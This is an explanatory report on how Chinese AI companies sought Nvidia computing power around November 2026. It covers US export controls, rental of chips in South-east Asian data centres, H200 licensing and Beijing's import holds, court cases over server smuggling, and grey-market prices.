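# Chinese AI companies' rush for Nvidia computing power in November 2026

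## What Chinese AI companies need from Nvidia and what US law restricts

In November 2026 Chinese AI companies rushed to reserve computing power in data centres outside China that run on chips from Nvidia, the Californian company whose processors train and run most large AI models. They feared new US limits after a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He admitted on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded the woman was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026), a Reuters story, described the rush on 12 November, the day Huang resigned. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), also from Reuters, found computing projects inside China worth more than 23 billion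 yuan (about US$3.2 billion; the headline uses Singapore dollars) that relied on Nvidia chips under US restrictions. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, filed a rule that requires licences for chips used to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, but the rule stayed in force.

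### Why a large model needs thousands of chips

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity needed to train an AI model and to run it each time somebody uses it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, using an enormous body of text. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a well-run project achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would take about 800 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023. Ten thousand H100s would take a month, provided they could work together as one machine.

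Getting many chips to work together on one model is difficult. A model with a trillion parameters fills about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes up one byte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 13 chips. Training needs several times more memory, mostly for the records that track how far to shift each parameter. Engineers therefore split both the model and the text across many chips, which have to pool their results after each of many thousands of steps. If the links between chips are slow, expensive processors sit idle. This is why a thousand chips in each of ten cities are much less useful for training than ten thousand in one building. Even the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model is famous for its low training cost, needed a cluster. It reported that it trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia chips over roughly two months.

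Running a finished model is easier to distribute than training one because each copy needs far fewer chips, but a company with millions of users needs many copies. When running a model, memory speed also often matters more than arithmetic speed, because the chips have to read much of the model from memory to produce each piece of text.

### Why developers prefer Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's most important competitor in China is Huawei. In principle, a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and floor space. The large, fast memory next to the processor in Nvidia's data-centre chips and the company's own high-speed links between chips are harder to replace. In the H100, these links move 900 gigabytes a second between neighbouring chips.

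Chinese AI companies also rely on Nvidia's software. Nvidia launched its programming platform, CUDA, in 2007, and AI researchers have been writing code for it ever since. A team that switches to another maker's chip has to rewrite and retune the low-level code it depends on. When a training run fails, the team also has to work out whether the fault lies in the model or in the unfamiliar hardware.

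Chinese opinion has shifted on how much this still matters. *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes two analysts interviewed by the news agency AFP. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that Chinese companies still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. Poe Zhao, who founded the publication Hello China Tech, agreed that Nvidia's chips make top-level work "faster and easier" but thought they were "no longer the only path". Market figures fit both remarks. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, who put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55% in 2025, although Washington had kept the company's best products out of the country for three years.

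### The chips

Nearly all of this episode concerns five Nvidia products. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Blackwell came next. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications to compare the products' peak arithmetic speed on 8-bit numbers, with the B200 representing Blackwell.

| Chip | First sold | Computing power (H100 = 1) | May Nvidia sell it to China? (December 2026) |
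|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | Only with a US licence |
| H800 | 2023 | 1, with slower links between chips | Only with a US licence |
| H20 | 2024 | About 0.15, with fast memory | Only with a US licence; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| H200 | 2024 | 1, with more and faster memory | Only with a US licence; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Blackwell (B200) | 2024 | About 2.3 | No |

A newer generation, Rubin, is also off limits to China.

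Because data centres hold different mixtures of these chips, analysts often convert a stock into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. On the figures in the table, 1,000 B200s count as about 2,300 H100 equivalents and 1,000 H20s as about 150. Kok and colleagues report a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that Chinese companies would have access to about one million H100 equivalents in overseas data centres at the end of 2026. The conversion ignores memory and networking, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running models. It also counts an H800 as equal to an H100 even in a large training cluster, where the H800's slower links reduce performance.

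### The US controls, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022, the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security recounts in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls cover Nvidia's processors even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the rules extend to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. They also apply after a chip's first sale, so a company in Singapore that sends an H100 on to Shanghai needs a US licence, just as an exporter in California does.

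*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think-tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains why the US restricts ordinary commercial companies when its stated worry was military. It points to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to give the armed forces access to the best commercial AI. If that strategy works, a rule that covers only military buyers won't stop the military from benefiting from the chips, and the remaining option is to restrict all Chinese buyers. The analysis also interprets the policy as aiming to choke off China's AI and supercomputing industries for its own sake.

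The 2022 rule counted a chip as advanced only if it crossed two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay under the second. It matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. It also concludes that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, even though that is inefficient.

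BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The new rules dropped link speed as a test, according to the consultancy Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. High arithmetic power alone was now enough to restrict a chip, so the H800 came under control. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had little enough arithmetic power to stay under the new limits but faster memory than the H100. It was poor for training models but rather good for running them. The Trump administration stopped H20 shipments as well in April 2025, but three months later it assured Nvidia that sales could resume, Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

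In January 2025, before that reversal and days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers, each with licence requirements for advanced chips, and controlled the export of some model weights, the trained parameters of a finished model. Industry and several allied governments objected. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS began to withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a replacement, but none came for a year and a half. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of it, according to the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote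 Access* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) meanwhile eased restrictions on sales to China. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, making it possible to license sales of the H200. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in the table.

### Exporting a chip and renting one

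All these controls applied to the chip itself, based on where it went and who received it. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to use 10,000 H100s. A supplier would need a US licence to ship them to Shenzhen. It would also need one to ship them to the developer's own subsidiary in Malaysia, because since 17 November 2023 the requirement has covered companies with a Chinese parent wherever they are. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips, install them in its own building in Johor, Malaysia, and rent them to the developer by the hour. The developer would send its code and data over the network and collect the trained model the same way.

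"US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the fund manager Stephen Wu told AFP in interviews quoted by China Money Network. That is nearly right, but it leaves out the licence requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of that requirement into a different section of the regulations, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule, some companies wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS issued on 31 May, confirmed that it still applied. A Chinese company therefore could not lawfully open a Malaysian office and order chips to it without a licence, and had to buy computing power from somebody else's data centre instead.

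The gap is older than the chip controls. Supplying cloud computing power has not counted as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. This reading was sensible in the early days of cloud computing, because the machine stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of a calculation. It became awkward once those results could be an advanced AI model, which the chip controls exist to hinder.

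It was unclear whether BIS could close the gap under its existing powers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a perceived hole in the bureau's authority, which helped the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) pass the House of Representatives in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department directly regulate remote access, the use of controlled chips in another country over a network. The Senate had not passed it when the rush began. BIS's November rule instead requires a licence for the chips themselves when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so it would be too strong to say that everyone agreed all such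 deals had been lawful.

By the autumn of 2026, Chinese companies had three routes to Nvidia computing power. They could buy chips under a US licence, mainly the H200, until Nvidia said on 17 November that it had ended those shipments (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). They could buy restricted chips on China's grey market, outside Nvidia's authorised sales, where some of the supply was smuggled. Or they could rent computing power abroad, which provided roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to the Hutong analyst's estimate in Kok and colleagues. Renting spared them the legal risk of smuggled hardware and gave them access to chips, including Blackwell, that they could not have imported under any US licence. It also left them dependent on a provider that needed further deliveries from Nvidia and could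 cut off their access, a risk they did not face with chips already running in China.

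## Renting Nvidia computing power abroad, 2022 to October 2026

In October 2022, the first US controls cut off Chinese companies' imports of Nvidia's best chips. The companies then turned to renting computing power in South-east Asia, where data centres could lawfully run the same hardware, as Mustaffa (2026) recounts in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. By the autumn of 2026, data-centre companies in the region were borrowing billions of dollars to expand, and some depended on Chinese customers for most of their income.

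### One rental, step by step

Malaysian operators that rent Nvidia chips to Chinese developers usually need to sign a customer before they build a data centre. Land, power equipment and servers are very expensive, so operators sign long leases with large customers and borrow against the expected rent (황, 2026). Chinese customers in the region have typically committed for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think-tank. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators also reserve large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients. Locking in the price can be worth more to them than the penalty for leaving the power unused.

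Once it has the loan, the operator orders its servers. Nvidia sells processors to a server maker, which sells finished racks to the operator. The operator then owns the chips, although its bank may be able to seize them if it defaults. The developer in Beijing never owns a chip. Its engineers start and monitor the run over the network, then download the finished parameters. A 1,000-gigabyte model takes only a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second line.

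One deal in Indonesia followed the same pattern. Aivres, a server company based in the United States, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Each rack holds 72 chips, so Indosat got 2,304 chips at roughly $43,000 each. Before the sale, Aivres had found Indosat a customer to rent the chips, a Chinese start-up called INF Tech that could not have imported them itself. INF Tech's founder also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai.

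Renting chips for years costs considerably more than buying them, because the rent must also cover electricity, the building, interest and the provider's profit. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, the Carnegie Endowment reports. That is $80,000 a chip, nearly twice what Indosat paid, though the comparison is rough because the two deals involve different products.

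US law allowed such deals because the operator in Johor made no further export when it let somebody use its machines. There were limits, though. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese business magazine Caijing, lists three ways in which a Chinese customer could still break US law:

- renting controlled computing power without permission while on a US blacklist, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List;
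- hiding its real owner behind a shell company or giving the provider false documents;
- moving the chips themselves to China.

Who owned the chips also mattered. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies could either buy computing power in South-east Asian data centres or install their own server cabinets there. Installing cabinets that held restricted chips would trigger the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. This helps explain why Chinese companies usually used chips that someone else owned.

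### Who rented

The earliest systematic evidence comes from public tenders. Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents that Chinese organizations had posted over about a year up to 2024. It found that at least 11 of these organizations had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services, according to the security news site OODA Loop. The Carnegie Endowment describes the 11 as linked to the state. Four named Amazon Web Services as the provider, though they went through Chinese intermediaries. A tender proves only that a buyer wanted the service, and these buyers were small compared with the companies that came later.

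In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in South-east Asian data centres. The report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Neither company commented. The sources said training abroad had risen steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. The H20 had been the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could lawfully import, so losing it made leasing in Malaysia more attractive. The companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran.

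According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek was training its models in China rather than abroad, on a large stock of Nvidia chips it had built up before the bans. It was also working with Huawei, which had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou. Even the companies that rented abroad kept some work in China. They are not allowed to send private data out of the country, so adapting a model to a Chinese bank's or hospital's records has to be done there. They were also increasingly running finished models on Chinese-made chips. People who work in data centres told Caijing that many companies had settled on training models abroad and running them at home for day-to-day use. Alibaba and ByteDance also used overseas sites to serve customers outside China, which had nothing to do with getting round controls.

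In July 2026 the practice became a political issue in Washington. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best US models in several tests. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of training its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s, another Blackwell product, in Thailand. He also accused it of distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that it opposed politicising technology and trade, according to Wallstreetcn. Kratsios presented the Thai cluster as a way round US controls, but if Moonshot only rented it, the deal looked much like those Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly been making for at least a year.

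### How much computing power they rented

There is no official count of the computing power Chinese firms use overseas, and published estimates differ. Hutong Research's estimate of about 30% of their total is the judgement of one analyst, Sigrid Wang, and Kok and colleagues quote it without giving a calculation.

The Institute for Progress published more detailed figures in October 2026. It counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and overseas cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of the South China Morning Post's report. The institute expected Chinese companies to have 4.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later, with the part accessed remotely growing from about 1 million to 2.8 million. 정 (2026) writes in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* that the institute put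 remote access at about 24% of the current total and smuggled chips at 22%.

The projection for 2027 assumes that the trend before the November rule continues, with operators still receiving new chips and Chinese customers still renting them. Rental would then supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies gain during 2027, or 43%, and its share of the total would rise to about a third. This makes rental more important to Chinese plans than its share in 2026 suggests. The institute also used its findings to argue for tighter limits on overseas cloud access, smuggling and legal chip sales.

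If Hutong's 30% applied to the institute's total, Chinese companies would be renting about 1.4 million H100 equivalents instead of 1 million. The estimates may differ because one leaves out smuggled chips that the other includes. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calls the true amount unknown but calculates that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's own computing power. If so, rental would supply at least 37% of the combined total, well above both other estimates.

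A rough check against data-centre capacity in Johor suggests that one million rented H100 equivalents across all countries is physically plausible. The research firm Structure Research found that customers had contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts there, up from less than 0.4 gigawatts at the end of 2023, according to Wallstreetcn. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a million would need about 1.4 gigawatts. But some of Johor's contracted capacity has not been built yet, and US cloud companies and other customers will use part of it.

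### DayOne and its largest customer

DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is one operator that has come to depend heavily on these customers. It began as the international business of GDS, a large Chinese data-centre operator, which spun it off and reduced its stake, as Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* describes. GDS still held shares worth more than $2.2 billion in early 2026, according to w.media's *DayOne plans to raise US$ 5 billion in US IPO*.

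DayOne rents out space wholesale, by the megawatt, according to the research firm Sacra. Its customers pay for a building with power and cooling, and the servers usually belong to the customer or a third company. This can involve more companies than the Johor example. DayOne can own the hall while a non-Chinese cloud company owns the Nvidia chips in it and a Chinese developer uses them, so DayOne can lose rent because of chips it doesn't own.

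DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer and 84.3% from its two largest, according to Reuters figures cited by 황. Reuters believed the largest customer was ByteDance. In October 2026, DayOne obtained about $3.67 billion in further financing to expand in Johor.

If its largest customer left, DayOne would keep $31 of every $100 in revenue. If its debt payments exceeded that, revenue could not cover them even if DayOne had no other costs. For illustration, if DayOne had been spending $40 of the original $100 on running costs and $40 on debt payments, it would have had $20 left. After the loss, running costs might fall to $20, because empty halls use little electricity, leaving $11 to cover the same $40 in debt payments. The new $3.67 billion in financing would add about $257 million a year in interest at an assumed rate of 7%, and interest usually starts to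 build up before a new hall earns any rent.

A complete and sudden loss is the extreme case. A tenant on a long lease normally has to pay even if it doesn't use the space, though some contracts may let it leave if the law changes. ByteDance also needs overseas data centres to serve its users outside China, so a US rule on AI chips would not necessarily threaten all of its spending at DayOne. DayOne could look for new tenants, but to replace 69% of its revenue it would have to more than triple its business with other customers. 황 notes that operators with a broader customer base, including the big US technology companies, can more easily replace Chinese demand.

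### The argument over rental

Those who wanted to leave rental open pointed to the money and influence it brought. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Nvidia makes a sale, and if the provider is American, a US cloud company earns the rent too. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Huang and others who shared his view argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on US computing power. Rental also gives Washington more control than a sale does, because a provider can check who its customer is and cut it off, and neither is possible once a chip is in China.

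The claim about dependence is the weaker part of this case, because it holds only if Beijing relaxes its push for self-reliance while US chips remain available, and there is little sign of that. Asia Times reports that when the Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales, the Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. Companies may still prefer Nvidia, though, and each model they train abroad means one fewer trained on Huawei's chips.

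The case for closing off rental is simpler. A model trained in Johor is as good as the same model trained in Shanghai, and the developer can download it in an afternoon, so anyone who supports the chip controls has a strong reason to extend them to rental. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. It says Chinese labs are close to US models because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the controls and their distillation of American models, and that the US has only a limited time to secure its lead. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it would gain from the policy it recommends.

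The Institute for Progress estimated that the US had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet found Chinese models only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews. The institute names distillation as a key reason. If that is right, cutting off rented chips would leave Chinese companies one of the cheapest ways to catch up. A cutoff would still hurt them, because training a model the size of Kimi K3 requires a large cluster, wherever the training data comes from.

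Rhodium Group estimated how each policy would change the ratio of computing power installed in the US to the total available to Chinese firms. If Chinese rental went through the large US cloud companies, the ratio would fall from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 or 3 by 2030, depending on how many chips China could make itself. Strict enforcement would raise it from 6 to 12 in 2027, but only part of that increase comes from rental, because the scenario also includes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licences. As a rough guess based on the Institute for Progress's figures, removing the 2.8 million rented H100 equivalents would cut China's 2027 total by about a third and raise a ratio of 6 to roughly 9. China's own production matters more by 2030, when Rhodium's ratio under strict enforcement ranges from 5 if Chinese chipmakers do well to 17 if they do badly.

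A partial ban could also move the business without reducing it. Chinese companies could rent from data centres inside or outside the United States, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that restricting only rentals outside the country would encourage them to switch to American data centres. It favoured restricting both, as RASA would.

The oversight that supporters of rental valued was largely theoretical, because Washington did not know who was renting what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that cloud providers should have to identify their customers, even if the government did not intend to stop those customers from renting. In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wallstreetcn describes this as the first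 time the bureau's enforcement staff had made rental a priority alongside smuggling.

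## Nvidia chips inside China, 2022 to early November 2026

Chinese companies rented computing power abroad largely because they could buy so few of Nvidia's best chips at home. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the chips designed for China, such as the H800 and H20, made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal. In 2026 Washington began licensing a much better chip, the H200. But Beijing kept most of the H200s out, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping them. That left the grey market, where the asking price for an H200 server had tripled in a year.

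### Washington's licences and Nvidia's halt

After a 2025 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Huang lobbied for months, and in January 2026 BIS started reviewing applications one by one, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. To get a share of the proceeds, the US government imposed a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

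The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, also a maximum of one million in total. A million H200s would have matched all the computing power that the institute expected Chinese companies to be renting abroad at the end of 2026.

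Actual sales were much smaller. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to giving a reason when he said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle reports. That suggests political pressure, and BIS had filed its remote-access rule the day before. The reason could also be commercial, because Nvidia's Chinese customers already had a huge stock of H200s that their own government would not let them import.

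### Why Beijing held back chips its companies needed

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved their entry to the mainland. Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the figure, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong like the mainland, so Nvidia should already have had US licences for these chips.

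The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in the latest quarter, its $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 a chip, far below any plausible price for an H200. Either Nvidia sold most of them earlier, or it had not yet counted them as sales, or the two sources overstated the stock.

In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. One person told Reuters that several large internet companies ended up with about 10,000 chips each. That is enough for a serious training cluster, though it is a tenth of what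 Washington would have allowed.

The rest were of little use in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 600,000 H200s would need about 840 megawatts.

China was short of computing power, and the chips in Hong Kong had the power of about 600,000 H100s, equal to 13% of the total the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have at the end of the year. The industry ministry and the planning commission did not answer Reuters' questions. Reuters interpreted the stockpile as a sign that Beijing was reluctant to rely more heavily on American technology, and there are good reasons for such reluctance.

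American supply had proved unreliable in 2025, when H20 sales stopped and restarted. A company that builds its data centres and software around Nvidia risks losing its supplier whenever US policy changes, and Nvidia's halt in November showed that even licensed chips carried this risk.

Beijing also wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers. Engineers who can get H200s have little reason to spend months rewriting their code for Huawei's processors, and without that work Huawei's software stays worse than Nvidia's. The conditions The Information described fit this aim. Officials permitted H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

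But Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap. SMIC, the country's top contract chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping out H200s will not increase its sales this year.

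So the policy makes sense mainly as a long-term bet. Chinese chipmakers and their investors are more likely to build factories if they expect a protected market when those factories open. The benefits could take a long time to arrive, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. Renting abroad made the wait easier, because a company without H200s in Shanghai could still train on Blackwell chips in Johor. The US rule of 16 November threatened to take away that option.

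Chinese companies had not entirely stopped buying from Nvidia either. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. At list prices, the cards would cost over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's H200-type sales to China in the latest quarter. The figures are for orders, not deliveries, but they suggest the largest companies were still far from ready to do without Nvidia.

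### What court and procurement records reveal

The most important court case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into finished machines. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert the servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations.

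Prosecutors say a South-east Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, supposedly for its own use. They allege that a substantial portion went to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say the group used false paperwork and thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and, later, a US government inspector. If so, warehouse inspections did not reliably show where the chips had gone.

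The contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), although Reuters wrote on 12 November that the defendants had not been convicted. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men.

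Indonesia's Indosat paid $43,000 a chip for Blackwell hardware. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 58,000 chips, and the $510 million about 12,000. The real numbers depend on the mix of chips, but 12,000 would be enough for a leading developer's training cluster. In a smaller case the same month, prosecutors accused three people of trying to send millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips to China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026).

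In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought Nvidia H200s despite being on a US blacklist, according to Chinese procurement records reported by Reuters (Baptista, 2026, *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). The university has close ties to the Chinese military and does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. Washington has restricted exports to it since 2001.

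The university bought only two H200 chips from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to TradingView's *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (2026). Two H200s are enough to run a medium-sized model or do research, but too few to train a leading model. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the procurement notice does not confirm that the chips arrived or where they came from. They could have been smuggled, or resold after entering China under a US licence.

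The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing power from Chinese companies, which gave it access to H200s and other advanced Nvidia chips. Reuters found similar purchases and rentals by other universities and research institutes in 26 Chinese records, and some of these institutions had links to defence. Once chips are in China, a blacklisted user can rent them from a Chinese company, and US officials have little chance of finding out. Critics of H200 licences worry about this because a licence can name the first customer but can't easily control who uses the chips later.

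Another case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose former executive Alice Huang was the woman in the Jensen Huang scandal. According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It denies illegally diverting any to China. On 27 November, Bloomberg reported that a rack of Blackwell chips was at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang, and that a company called Shuoyao had pledged it as security for a $14 million loan (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. Gigabyte, which made the rack, said it had sent it to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample. How it got to Shanghai is unconfirmed, according to Voltgrid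 News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

### Grey-market prices

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $840,000) for a server with eight H200s. This was about three times the price a year earlier, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the H200 figure was a quote, not a confirmed sale.

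At that price, each H200 costs 750,000 yuan, compared with the 437,350 yuan the university agreed to pay ten days before the end of the month. Part of the gap arises because a server also includes ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Sellers may also ask for more than they get. Two figures are too few to establish what a typical buyer was paying.

Still, the quote helps explain why companies preferred to rent. It comes to about $105,000 per H200, while Tencent's Japanese deal in December 2025 cost $80,000 per B200, a chip with more than twice the computing power. Per unit of computing power, the grey-market server was about three times as expensive, and the buyer still had to pay for electricity and a building. But the buyer could keep the server after a rental contract would have ended.

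Prices had tripled before Huang's scandal broke, so the scandal cannot have caused that rise. But it increased demand in November, when traders began stockpiling restricted chips.

### How many restricted chips reached China

Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. US officials estimated that year that China had only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. That estimate now looks far too low. The Financial Times found in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth had entered China in three months, according to Lee and Li's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. At Indosat's price, that would be over 23,000 chips, nearly as many as the officials' estimate for the total.

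Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made a more careful estimate of smuggled computing power in April 2026. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Because the authorities miss much smuggling, Epoch AI put the true figure between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

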